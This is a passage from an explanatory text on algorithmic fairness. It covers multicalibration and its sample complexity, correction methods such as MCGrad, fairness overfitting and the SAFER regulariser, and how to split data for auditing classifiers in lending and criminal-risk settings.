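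The extreme case is a constant classifier, such as a lender that refuses every applicant. It treats all subgroups equally, but no rejected applicant is better off. Minimising the error rate usually discourages this outcome, but less strongly when nearly everyone has the same true label, because a constant answer is then already quite accurate. A developer could add a rule that no subgroup's false positive rate may rise above its level before fairness training, though this would not limit the number of missed cases. The rule is also linear in the probabilities of the mix, so the same kind of game could enforce it. In the ten-person example, it would rule out labelling harmless older people as high risk without changing the best solution, which has a 35% error rate.

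A randomised classifier raises a different fairness problem, because two people with identical records can receive different answers. In that solution with a 35% error rate, a coin toss decides whether the court's tool labels the young defendants as high risk. The most accurate single classifier within the limit has an error rate of 40%, so avoiding randomisation adds 5 percentage points of error. That increase may be acceptable in a criminal court, where a defendant can reasonably demand a reason for the decision, but it is harder to justify in advertising.

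Kearns and colleagues leave the choice between accuracy and fairness to experts in the field and the people affected, and say it should depend on the stakes. The total error rate and the largest violation are not enough to make that choice, so a developer should also show them how many false positives and missed cases each protected group had before and after the fairness training.

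## Asking for accurate predictions in every subgroup

Training a classifier to equalise error rates usually makes it less accurate. The developer can instead require the probabilities behind its decisions to be right in every subgroup. For example, a lender's model might give an applicant a 70% chance of repaying a loan, and the lender can later choose a cut-off and approve everyone above it.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed requiring accurate predictions in every subgroup to prevent discrimination that arises while a model learns from data. In their example, members of a disadvantaged community are on average unlikely to repay a mortgage. A learning algorithm might focus on telling good risks from bad ones in the rest of the population, where there is more to gain, and give everyone in the community the same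 low probability of repayment. The lender would then refuse the community's qualified members, even if its own records could have identified them.

### Multiaccuracy, calibration and multicalibration

Let f be a person's predicted probability, and let y be 1 if the outcome is positive and 0 if it is negative. Each of these requirements allows a small error α:

| Requirement | What has to hold |
|---|---|
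| Multiaccuracy | In every subgroup in G, the average prediction is within α of the average outcome |
| Calibration | Among all people with the same prediction v, the average outcome is within α of v |
| Multicalibration | Among the members of any subgroup in G who have the same prediction v, the average outcome is within α of v |

In symbols, multicalibration means that for every subgroup g in G and every prediction v,

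|E[y | f = v, g(x) = 1] − v| ≤ α

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let a share α of each subgroup break this rule, because only a handful of people may receive some predictions.

A calibrated model can still make large errors for some subgroups. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of loan applicants, and 80% of the Black women and white men would repay, but only 40% of the Black men and white women. A model that gives everyone a 60% chance is calibrated overall, for each race and for each sex, but its prediction for Black women is 20 points too low. If G includes the four combinations of race and sex, multicalibration with a small α requires the model to predict about 80% for Black women and white men and about 40% for the other two groups.

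Multiaccuracy only requires predictions to be right on average in each subgroup. If every member of a subgroup has a 50% chance of repaying, a model could predict 100% for an arbitrary half of them and 0% for the rest. The average prediction would be right even though every individual prediction was wrong by 50 percentage points.

Unlike equal error rates, multicalibration rules out treating everyone equally badly. A model that gives everyone a 0% chance of repaying is multicalibrated only if almost nobody repays.

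### Correcting one set of people at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that turns any model into a multicalibrated one:

1. Start with an existing model's predictions, or with 0.5 for everyone.
2. Divide the predictions into levels, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. Look for a subgroup and a level where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than α. Skip sets that contain too few people.
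4. Shift the predictions of everyone in that set by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no such set remains, then give everyone in the same level the same prediction.

For multiaccuracy, the algorithm ignores the levels and shifts whole subgroups.

Suppose that in a population of 10,000, the model predicts 0.30 for each of 400 women over 60, but 180 of them (45%) have a positive outcome. The correction raises their predictions to 0.45. A person's squared error is (f − y)², so before the correction the total for these women is 180 × 0.49 + 220 × 0.09 = 108. Afterwards it is 180 × 0.3025 + 220 × 0.2025 = 99. The reduction is 9, or 0.0225 per woman, which is the square of the 0.15 shift. These women are 4% of the population, so the average squared error across the population falls by 0.04 × 0.0225 = 0.0009.

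The same calculation shows why the procedure must stop. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least α² times the set's share of the population, and squared error cannot fall below zero. Suppose α is 0.1, there are ten levels, every subgroup makes up at least 5% of the population, and the algorithm skips sets smaller than 1% of their subgroup. Each correction then lowers the error by at least 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.000005. If the algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, the initial error is 0.25, so it can make at most 50,000 corrections, however many subgroups G contains.

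Because subgroups overlap, the algorithm may have to correct some people's predictions more than once. But it cannot return to an earlier set of predictions, because every correction lowers the overall error.

A developer can therefore achieve multicalibration without giving up accuracy, at least when accuracy means squared error in the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model can come within 6α of the squared error of the best model in any chosen collection. Multicalibration differs from equal error rates in this respect because the true probabilities are multicalibrated for every possible family of subgroups, while decisions made from them can easily have unequal error rates. However, achieving multicalibration makes the model more complex, because each correction adds another rule, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*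 (2023) points out.

### Finding the next correction

Step 3 is the hard part when the list of subgroups is long. To search one prediction level, the developer can score each person by y − f. In the example, a woman with a positive outcome scores 0.7 and one with a negative outcome scores −0.3. The 400 women score a total of 180 × 0.7 − 220 × 0.3 = 60, an average of 0.15. The developer then has to find the subgroup with the highest or lowest total, which is the same kind of learning problem as an audit.

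Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a weak agnostic learner for the family G is enough to make a model multicalibrated, and that any method that achieves multicalibration can serve as a weak agnostic learner. Auditing has the same two-way link to weak agnostic learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no multicalibration algorithm can therefore be fast for every family. The learner can return a rule outside G, because the algorithm can still use it to shift predictions in a direction that lowers the squared error.

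### Why corrections overfit

Every correction lowers squared error in the sample, including corrections that respond to noise. Suppose everyone has a 30% chance of a positive outcome and the model predicts exactly that. In a set of 40 people, 18 or more (at least 45%) will have a positive outcome about 3% of the time, so a search of 1,000 such sets will find about 30. If the algorithm raises the predictions from 0.30 to 0.45 in a set with a 45% rate, squared error in the sample falls by 0.0225 times the set's share of the sample. Among new people, it rises by 0.0225 times the share who fit the same description.

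The usual corrections for multiple tests do not fully solve this problem, because each shift changes which people have the same prediction. The sets the algorithm checks in round 50 depend on the sample's results from the first 49 rounds, so nobody can list them in advance. Multiaccuracy avoids this difficulty because it requires checking only the subgroups themselves.

Collecting a fresh sample for every correction would take an enormous amount of data, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put a checking procedure between the algorithm and the sample. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set, and the procedure either confirms that it is close enough or returns a deliberately noisy estimate of the right value. Like the verdicts in a bias bounty, these responses reveal little about the sample, so the algorithm has less opportunity to overfit.

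The resulting guarantee still requires far more data than multiaccuracy does. If γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population, the sample sizes are on the order of

multiaccuracy: ln|G| / (α²γ)

multicalibration: ln|G| / (α^(11/2) × γ^(3/2))

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the sample size is 2,000 × ln|G| people for multiaccuracy and 28 million × ln|G| for multicalibration.

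The number of prediction levels matters too. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain that standard methods correct each level separately, so the correction for a level with too few people will not generalise. Wider levels contain more people but make the predictions coarser.

### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how much of this cost is unavoidable. It measures error as

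max over g in G of Σ Pr[f = v, g(x) = 1] × |E[y | f = v, g(x) = 1] − v|

where the sum runs over all predictions v. For each subgroup, this adds up the gaps at the different levels, weighted by the share of the population in each set. As with the weighted violation, small subgroups therefore count for less, and any subgroup whose share is below the permitted error ε passes automatically.

The paper proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, data on about 1/ε³ people is necessary and sufficient for multicalibration with error ε when the number of subgroups may grow as a fixed power of 1/ε. Ordinary calibration takes only about 1/ε², because a model that predicts the population's average outcome for everyone is calibrated, so the developer only has to estimate one average. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for calibration.

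If the number of subgroups is fixed, the rate is also 1/ε². Three subgroups divide people into at most eight kinds, according to which subgroups they belong to, and the developer can estimate the average outcome for each kind. But the number of kinds can double with each added subgroup. Ten subgroups can produce 1,024 kinds, and at ε = 0.05 estimating each average directly would need more data than the general method.

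The paper proves that 1/ε³ is necessary by constructing a prediction problem in which each person belongs to one of m types, where m is roughly 1/ε. The probability of a positive outcome rises from each type to the next. The exact probabilities contain a hidden code, in which each bit shifts one type's probability by about 1/m.

For any prediction v, the types whose true chance is below v are all at the lower end of the staircase. A small collection of subgroups can approximate every such lower section. A model that is calibrated in all these subgroups therefore cannot offset predictions that are too high for some types with predictions that are too low for others. Its predictions must be close to the true chances on average, and anyone who has the model can work out the code. But distinguishing two chances that differ by 1/m takes about m² observations, and there are m types, so learning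 the code takes about m³ people. With ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 types with 10,000 observations each, or a million people.

The method that achieves this rate processes people one at a time and updates its prediction rule after each outcome. For a new person, it picks one of the resulting rules at random. With K prediction levels and n people, rounding causes an error of about 1/K and sampling noise causes an error of about √(K/n). The two are equal when K is the cube root of n, so data on a million people allow about 100 levels, with an error of about 0.01 from each source. The original correction algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, requires about 1/ε⁷ people for an error of ε.

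Random predictions have the same drawback as randomised classifiers, since two identical applicants can receive different probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness without increasing the rate. Their method needs on the order of

(1/ε + ln|G|) / ε²

people, again apart from logarithmic factors. For the 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes/no attributes, ln|G| is about 11. At ε = 0.05, where 1/ε is 20, checking all of these conjunctions instead of one subgroup raises this figure by only about half.

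These methods keep track of every subgroup separately, which is impossible for very large families. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches the family only through a learning oracle. It needs about d/ε³ people for a family of VC dimension d, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for methods that list the subgroups. For linear threshold rules on 18 attributes, d is 19, so at ε = 0.05 the algorithm needs about 152,000 people and the listing methods about 15,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

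Okoroafor also shows that checking a finished model can be harder than training one. The error adds up gaps at different prediction levels, and a subgroup's predictions may be too high at one level and too low at another. The checker has to consider every pattern of high and low, which takes 1,024 searches for ten levels and about 10³⁰ for 100. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can always approximate the error closely in polynomial time, even for some families in which a single search is easy.

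A regulator can avoid this by using swap multicalibration, a stricter measure that takes the worst subgroup at each level separately. Checking it takes only two searches per level, and any model that passes at ε also passes the ordinary test.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Some uses do not need full multicalibration. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study models that are calibrated over the whole population and multiaccurate in each subgroup. They prove that when the number of subgroups grows as a power of 1/ε, this takes about 1/ε^(5/2) people with random predictions and about 1/ε^(8/3) without them. This requirement still allows a subgroup's high predictions to be too high and its low predictions too low, if the errors cancel out within the subgroup as a whole and across the population at each prediction level.

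Other uses need more than an average. A hospital planning its beds may want to predict a patient's expected length of stay, how much it could vary, and the risk of a very long stay. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that these quantities have to be calibrated together. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two. The variance is zero within each kind, but 1/4 when the two are combined in equal numbers. A model that predicts only variance therefore cannot be right both for each kind and for everyone. Predicting the average stay as well solves the problem, because the two kinds then get different predictions.

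For k such quantities, the paper proves a rate of about 1/ε^(k+2). The table compares the rates without constants and logarithms, so its figures show how the required sample size grows but can't be used to choose a sample size for a study.

| Requirement | Rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibration overall, with multiaccuracy | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 | 100,000 |
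| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration of two linked quantities | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration of three linked quantities | 1/ε⁵ | 3.2 million | 10 billion |

### When correction helps in practice

Data used for correction is usually unavailable for training the original model, so a fair test must compare a corrected model with one trained on all the data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in the first broad study of the question. The study included 40,000 experiments on eight data sets with ten kinds of model, from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters.

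They found that models already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in subgroups too. Correcting predictions by subgroup often added little, and on some tasks a much simpler method, isotonic regression, worked better. It adjusts all predictions along a single rising curve and ignores subgroups, so it has far less freedom to fit noise.

A newer method developed at Meta has had better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) corrects a model with gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each reduce the errors left by the ones before. The method gives the trees the model's prediction as an extra attribute. A tree can then pick out a set such as "women over 60 with a prediction between 0.2 and 0.3", so ordinary tree-building software can find and make the corrections. The developer names the attributes to protect but does not have to list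 any subgroups. Because the corrections change the predictions, the method repeats the process with the new predictions.

MCGrad has two main safeguards against overfitting. First, it holds back part of the data and stops adding rounds when the loss on that part starts to rise. If even the first round increases the loss, it leaves the original model unchanged. Second, it doesn't create sets with too little information. It measures a set's information by adding up f × (1 − f) over the members, where f is each member's prediction, and requires a total of at least 20. A set needs 80 people if their predictions are 50%, but about 2,000 if their predictions are 1%, because positive outcomes are then so rare that a small set may contain none.

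Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets, using logistic regression as the original model. They measured, in standard errors, the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any subgroup. The table shows the average reduction in this measure, first for a very large collection of subgroups that nobody had specified and then for a list of fewer than 15.

| Method | Unspecified subgroups | Listed subgroups |
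|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| One set of small trees (DFMC) | 12% | 51% |
| Original correction algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The original algorithm and DFMC both received the list, and most of their benefit went to the subgroups on it. The original algorithm also increased miscalibration among the unspecified subgroups on four data sets, while MCGrad never did. However, MCGrad's gains were small on two of the smaller data sets (3% with 11,079 records and 4% with 30,000), compared with 93% on one with 3.2 million. Part of this pattern may come from the measure, because the same miscalibration equals more standard errors in a larger sample.

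Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. That is true for MCGrad, but isotonic regression still did better than the original algorithm on the unspecified subgroups, and Hansen and colleagues had tested only older correction methods. The two studies also used different measures and different original models. Together, they suggest that correction is worth trying when the original model is poorly calibrated and data is plentiful, and that there is little to gain from it when the data set is small.

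Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, which fits one simple curve to all predictions. On another 120 models, it improved the log loss, a standard measure of how good probabilities are, in 89% of cases and overall calibration in 86%. But in the worst tenth of cases, overall calibration error rose by at least 8%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models with poor results and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. The production figures measure performance over all users, so they show that the method is usually safe to deploy but don't show whether it made predictions fairer to any subgroup.

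Researchers have started to explain theoretically why this approach works. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that the predictions are multiaccurate if the trees can shift them for whole subgroups. If the trees can also limit a shift to a range of predictions, the predictions are multicalibrated once the developer rounds them at the end. The method avoids rounding at every iteration but needs more complex trees to compensate, so it does not necessarily need less data than standard correction methods.

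### Accurate probabilities and unequal errors

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Suppose a court's tool gives every defendant a reoffending risk of either 60% or 20%, these risks are exactly right in every subgroup, and the court labels everyone above 50% as high risk. Two subgroups of 100 people might look like this:

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
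| People with a 20% risk | 50 | 80 |
| People who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, labelled high risk | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

A harmless member of subgroup A is three times as likely to be labelled high risk as a harmless member of the other subgroup, although every predicted probability is right. More data or a richer family of subgroups would not change this. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction, no model can be calibrated in two subgroups with different outcome rates and also have balanced errors between them.

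Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal errors need not be a sign of discrimination. They imagine forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days, with an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its dry days had higher predicted chances of rain than the other city's dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. They also give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi Jews to equalise false positives would give them worse information about their health.

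A criminal court may choose differently, because a false positive can deprive a harmless person of their liberty. It could bring subgroup A's false positive rate down to 11% by labelling as high-risk only a random third of the subgroup's members with a 60% risk. That would spare about 13 harmless people but miss 20 more who would reoffend. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to make such adjustments when subgroups overlap. A developer can therefore train one multicalibrated model and let each user see the trade-off and decide how far to equalise error rates.

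Multicalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as the truth. If the police arrest people in one neighbourhood more readily, a tool that predicts arrests can be perfectly multicalibrated and still overstate how much crime the residents commit. The available attributes limit the guarantee too. If the mortgage lender knows only whether applicants belong to the disadvantaged community, a predictor that gives all its members the same low probability can be multicalibrated, and the lender still refuses the qualified ones.

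## Checking that fairness holds on new people

A lender can train a classifier under fairness constraints or correct its predictions subgroup by subgroup, but both methods use records the lender already has. Future applicants are different people, and fairness overfitting can harm them in two ways.

A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint in the sample but not in the population. Suppose its false positive rate is 20% overall and 40% in a subgroup, and the training data contain 20 truly negative members of that subgroup. There is a 5% chance that the classifier wrongly labels at most four of the 20, in which case the disparity disappears from the sample. Training makes such luck far more likely, because it compares many classifiers and keeps one that meets the constraint. Among 100 unrelated classifiers with the same disparity, at least one will almost certainly look fair. When this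 failure occurs, the violation is within the limit on the training data but above it on held-out data.

The other is that training sacrifices accuracy to correct noise. Suppose the true false positive rate is 20% in every subgroup. In about 3% of subgroups with 20 truly negative members, the classifier will wrongly label eight or more of them. If the developer retrains it until a measured rate of 40% falls to 20%, and this halves every member's risk of a wrong label, the true rate falls from 20% to 10%, which creates a disparity. The classifier will probably also miss more of the subgroup's truly positive members. The gap shrinks on the training data but not on held-out data, and the held-out error rises.

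### Test results after 2018

Kearns and colleagues reported results from their 2018 experiments only on the training data. They expected fairness to carry over to new people much better than the worst-case theory suggests, but left test results for later work.

In *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, La Cava and Moore (2020) randomly split each of the same four data sets in half 50 times, each time training GerryFair on one half and testing it on the other. They compared it with methods that generate formulas from the attributes and feed the results into logistic regression. Each method produced 100 models, but only a fraction offered the best available trade-offs between error and unfairness on the test data. La Cava and Moore took this as a sign that most of the models were overfitted in error, unfairness or both. The inference is weak, because many of the models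 may have offered poor trade-offs on the training data too.

La Cava and Moore's comparison with random search is more suggestive. Models built from randomly generated formulas, with no further selection, had better typical test trade-offs than GerryFair on all four data sets. This would be expected if further optimisation mostly fitted noise, but they left the cause open. They also ran GerryFair for only 100 rounds, while the game had needed thousands of rounds to settle. They point out that the worst-treated subgroup may differ between the training and test halves, which could make the measured violation change sharply.

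*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* measured the problem more directly. On new people, violations among conjunctions mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit the classifiers had met in training.

Some excess is likely even without much overfitting. Minimising the error rate usually pushes the violation right up to the limit, so a small sampling error is enough to exceed it. A developer who needs a violation of at most 0.01 on new people could train with a limit of about 0.007, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat further.

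### How group size affects fairness overfitting

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the fairness generalisation error as the average gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They measured it for neural networks on COMPAS, comparing men with women. Ordinary training and three kinds of fairness penalty all produced this error, especially when there was little data. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties reduced the error slightly and others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

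They also prove a limit on this error. In its simplest form, for statistical parity between two groups of n₀ and n₁ people out of n, it is

error ≤ √(n/2 × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² × I)

Here I is the mutual information between the finished model and the people in the training data. It is zero if the model ignores the data and grows as the model depends more closely on the particular people in it. With n = 1,000 and I = 1, the limits are:

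| Size of the two groups | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 9 points |
| 900 and 100 | 24 points |
| 980 and 20 | 104 points |

No gap can exceed 100 points, so the last limit guarantees nothing. The smaller group affects the limit most because one person's prediction can change its average more. If the constraint concerns error rates, each group is further divided by true label, and the limit depends on the smallest resulting group. If five people in a group of 20 are truly positive, the relevant number is at most five. Laakom and colleagues' theorems cover only comparisons between two groups, not a search through thousands.

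A remedy based on the theory is to draw half of each training batch from each group. The table shows the percentage-point gap between men and women on COMPAS test data.

| Fairness penalty | 250 records | 250, balanced | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing helped in every case, though its effect on Prejudice Remover was small. Reduced overfitting can't fully explain the benefit, because overfitting should shrink as data accumulate, but without balancing, the gap under HSIC was almost the same with 2,500 records as with 250. Balancing probably made the penalty more effective. However, balancing is hard to extend to many subgroups, since a batch of 256 people cannot include someone from each of 1,024 full combinations.

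### Penalising only the gaps that the data support

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* addresses the second failure, correcting gaps that are only noise. An ordinary fairness penalty depends on a subgroup's measured gap, no matter how few people were measured. The paper's method, SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), discounts the part of the gap that chance could explain.

For each subgroup, SAFER calculates a likelihood-ratio statistic, Λ. This measures how much better the data fit two separate rates, one for the subgroup and one for everyone else, than a single shared rate. In large samples √Λ is close to the gap divided by its standard error, so 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level. The part of the gap that SAFER penalises is approximately

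gap × (1 − 1.96/√Λ)

if √Λ is above 1.96, and close to zero otherwise.

For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of a subgroup's truly positive members and 85% of those in a much larger comparison group. If the subgroup has 20 truly positive members, √Λ is 1.7 and SAFER penalises almost none of the 15-point gap. With 100 such members it penalises about 7 points, and with 1,000 about 13. The cut-off is gradual, but a gap 5 points below the threshold has less than 1% of its normal influence on training.

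Training needs quantities that change smoothly, and yes/no decisions don't. Many methods use predicted probabilities instead, but these can hide a disparity in decisions or show one that doesn't exist. If everyone in one group has a prediction of 49% and everyone in another has 51%, a cut-off of 50% gives the two groups opposite decisions, although their average predictions differ by only 2 points. SAFER replaces each decision with a steep curve centred on the cut-off, so people close to the cut-off affect training most.

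SAFER also treats the threshold as fixed during each adjustment of the classifier. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the gap look less certain instead of making it smaller. SAFER adds a small penalty without a threshold as well, because gaps would otherwise stop shrinking as they approached their thresholds. On COMPAS, measured unfairness under the strongest penalty was more than three times as high without this extra term.

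Using the likelihood ratio instead of the Wald test matters most for tiny groups whose members nearly all receive the same decision, because the Wald test is unreliable there. On the Adult dataset, such groups made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty in a version of the method that used the Wald statistic.

The paper scores each gap by the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or as 0 if the interval includes zero. An interval from 4 to 20 points scores 4, and one from −3 to 27 scores 0. The intervals come from Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test. The next table gives the lowest log loss at which each method at least halved the average score on test data. Lower log loss is better, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.69.

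| Data set | Training records | Subgroups | Records per subgroup | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 20 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 71 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 16 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 15,000 | 285 | 53 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS Coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 352 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The paper reports a mean subgroup size of about 20 on Adult and 16 on German Credit, but these figures are the number of records divided by the number of subgroups. The subgroups overlap, and each person belongs to about 15 of them on Adult and seven on German Credit. The true averages are therefore around 300 and 110 members, although many of the narrowest subgroups are tiny.

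SAFER had the lowest log loss on every data set, but the scoring favours a method that targets statistically supported gaps. Much of the advantage also seems to come from the smoothed decisions. On Adult, using raw probabilities raised SAFER's log loss from about 0.43 to 0.57 at an equally low level of measured unfairness. Removing the significance threshold made no difference on COMPAS and did harm on Adult only when the penalty was strong.

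The threshold mattered most on German Credit, where there was almost nothing to correct. Without any fairness penalty, the classifier averaged 0.3 statistically supported violations among 31 subgroups. As the penalty's weight rose from 1 to 20, log loss stayed near 0.53 with the threshold, but without it, log loss reached 0.60 at a weight of 5 and about 0.69 at 20. A model that ignored applicants' records and gave everyone a 70% chance of good credit, the share who had it, would have done better than that last result, with a log loss of 0.61.

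However, the two versions performed alike at a weight of 1, and the ordinary penalty did almost as well as SAFER when its weight was well chosen. A developer could avoid most of this damage by watching held-out log loss while increasing the weight. The threshold mainly makes a badly chosen weight less harmful.

A simulation shows overfitting more clearly because its designers knew the true gaps. It included 12 small groups with a true 15-point gap and about six truly positive members each in the training data. Their average measured gaps were:

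| Training method | Gap on training data | Gap on new people |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 18.5 points | 20.0 points |
| Ordinary penalty | 9.5 points | 16.3 points |
| SAFER | 8.7 points | 12.9 points |

The ordinary penalty reduced the training gap by 9.0 points but the gap on new people by only 3.7, so more than half of the apparent improvement was overfitting. SAFER reduced the training gap by 9.8 points and the gap on new people by 7.1. Both methods made predictions much worse, raising log loss from 0.36 to about 0.46. Among larger groups with real gaps, SAFER left less unfairness than the ordinary penalty at a similar log loss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

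SAFER's main weakness is that it can leave a real disparity uncorrected. In another simulation, a true 15-point gap crossed the threshold 9% of the time in groups with about five truly positive members, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. The weighted violation also gives small groups little protection, but SAFER's threshold falls as records accumulate, so collecting more data can allow it to correct a small group's disparity. A looser significance level would protect smaller groups sooner but would also correct more noise. Even at the 5% level, SAFER corrects some noise because it does not adjust for the number of subgroups.

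The paper recommends publishing each subgroup's size, measured gap and confidence interval, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. It treats a subgroup below the threshold as unresolved. Anyone who suspects harm in a group too small to test can look for other evidence, such as which attributes the classifier uses and how the organisation acts on its decisions.

### Separate data for separate tasks

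The first failure, a constraint that holds only in the sample, needs a different remedy. In the usual training game, the Learner and the Auditor share one data set. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives them separate ones. The Learner fits the classifier to the training data, and the Auditor sets the penalties according to violations in a second set. Memorising the training records does not reduce violations in the second set, so the penalties keep rising until the classifier treats the people in that set fairly too.

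Cotter and colleagues prove that violations in the second set are then close to those in the population, however complex the classifier is. But the second set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of constraints, because each penalty is another way for that set to influence the classifier. Going from New York's 23 groups to the 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes/no attributes would take about 2,600 times as many records. Auditing a finished classifier needs far less data, because the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

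The experiments compared this approach with training on both sets combined, so each version used the same total amount of data. In a simulation designed to encourage overfitting, separate sets brought the classifier closer to meeting its constraint on test data but slightly reduced its accuracy. The benefit was greatest for the largest neural networks and smallest for linear classifiers. Separate sets also improved results on real data, including COMPAS and Adult, though the practical versions of the algorithm have no formal guarantee.

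The second set can be overfitted too, as Cotter and colleagues warn. A developer with enough data should therefore divide it at random into four parts before training:

| Part | Use | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the classifier | Error is much lower here than in the other parts |
| Constraint | Set the fairness penalties | Violations are within the limit here but above it in the next two parts |
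| Search | Find the worst-treated subgroups | A large gap found here almost disappears in the test data |
| Test | Measure the finished classifier once | A gap found in the search persists here |

The search needs its own part of the data because training has already reduced the violations in the constraint data, and some of them now look small only by luck. Developers with less data can combine the training and constraint parts, as most methods do, but should keep the other two separate.

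If the search produces ten candidate subgroups, estimating all their rates to within 5 points takes about 1,200 people from each. If each subgroup makes up a tenth of the population, the test set needs about 12,000 people. Dividing the 1,000 records of German Credit into four would leave 250 in each part, too few to estimate even an overall rate near 50% that precisely.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a way to run the final test using only held-out data, without assuming anything about its distribution. The test certifies a classifier if the confidence intervals for the subgroups' disparities contain zero. This standard is weak for small groups because their intervals are wide, so a developer should instead require each whole interval to lie within a chosen tolerance.

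The test should also use the classifier in the form that people will encounter. Suppose the training game returns a mix that accepts only Black men and white women 60% of the time, and only Black women and white men the other 40%. Black women then have a 40% chance of acceptance, 10 points below the overall rate. If the lender avoids random decisions by always giving the more likely answer, it will reject every Black woman. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) gives separate limits, for a randomised classifier and for its majority vote, on how far the true gap between two groups can differ from the measured one.

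### Reusing a test set

A developer whose classifier fails the final test will want to change the classifier and try again. If the developer reuses the test data, they start to influence the classifier and gradually lose their value as a check.

Suppose a subgroup has 200 truly negative members in the test set, its true false positive rate is 30%, and the overall rate is 20%. The developer tests 20 versions of the classifier, all with these same true rates, and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. If the versions' sampling errors are unrelated, that measured gap will average about 4 percentage points, although the true gap is 10. Developers can recognize this problem when each new version does better on the familiar test set but results on fresh data stay the same.

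Testing many versions requires a much larger sample when the developer designs each one in response to earlier results. With 100 versions chosen in advance, the formula for many estimates requires about 1,660 members of the subgroup to measure every rate to within 5 points. If the developer instead designs each version after learning whether the previous one passed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different classifier. Covering all of them takes about 14,600 members. If the developer sees exact rates instead of pass-or-fail results, there are many more possibilities, and the guarantee weakens further.

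*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a similar condition for statistical parity between two groups. A measured gap carries over to the population only if the classifier's dependence on the sample grows more slowly than the sample and neither group's share shrinks towards zero. A stricter fairness limit does not make the measurement more reliable.

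An independent organisation could hold the test data, report only whether a classifier passed, and limit the number of attempts. Bias bounties protect their held-out data in much the same way. After the last attempt, the developer would need a new sample.

### Auditing after an update

An audit applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* notes that a full audit can take several months, during which the owner may have good reasons to change the model. An earlier proposal would forbid any change to the model's answers about the people in the audit. But such an audit needs so many people that the owner could hardly change the model.

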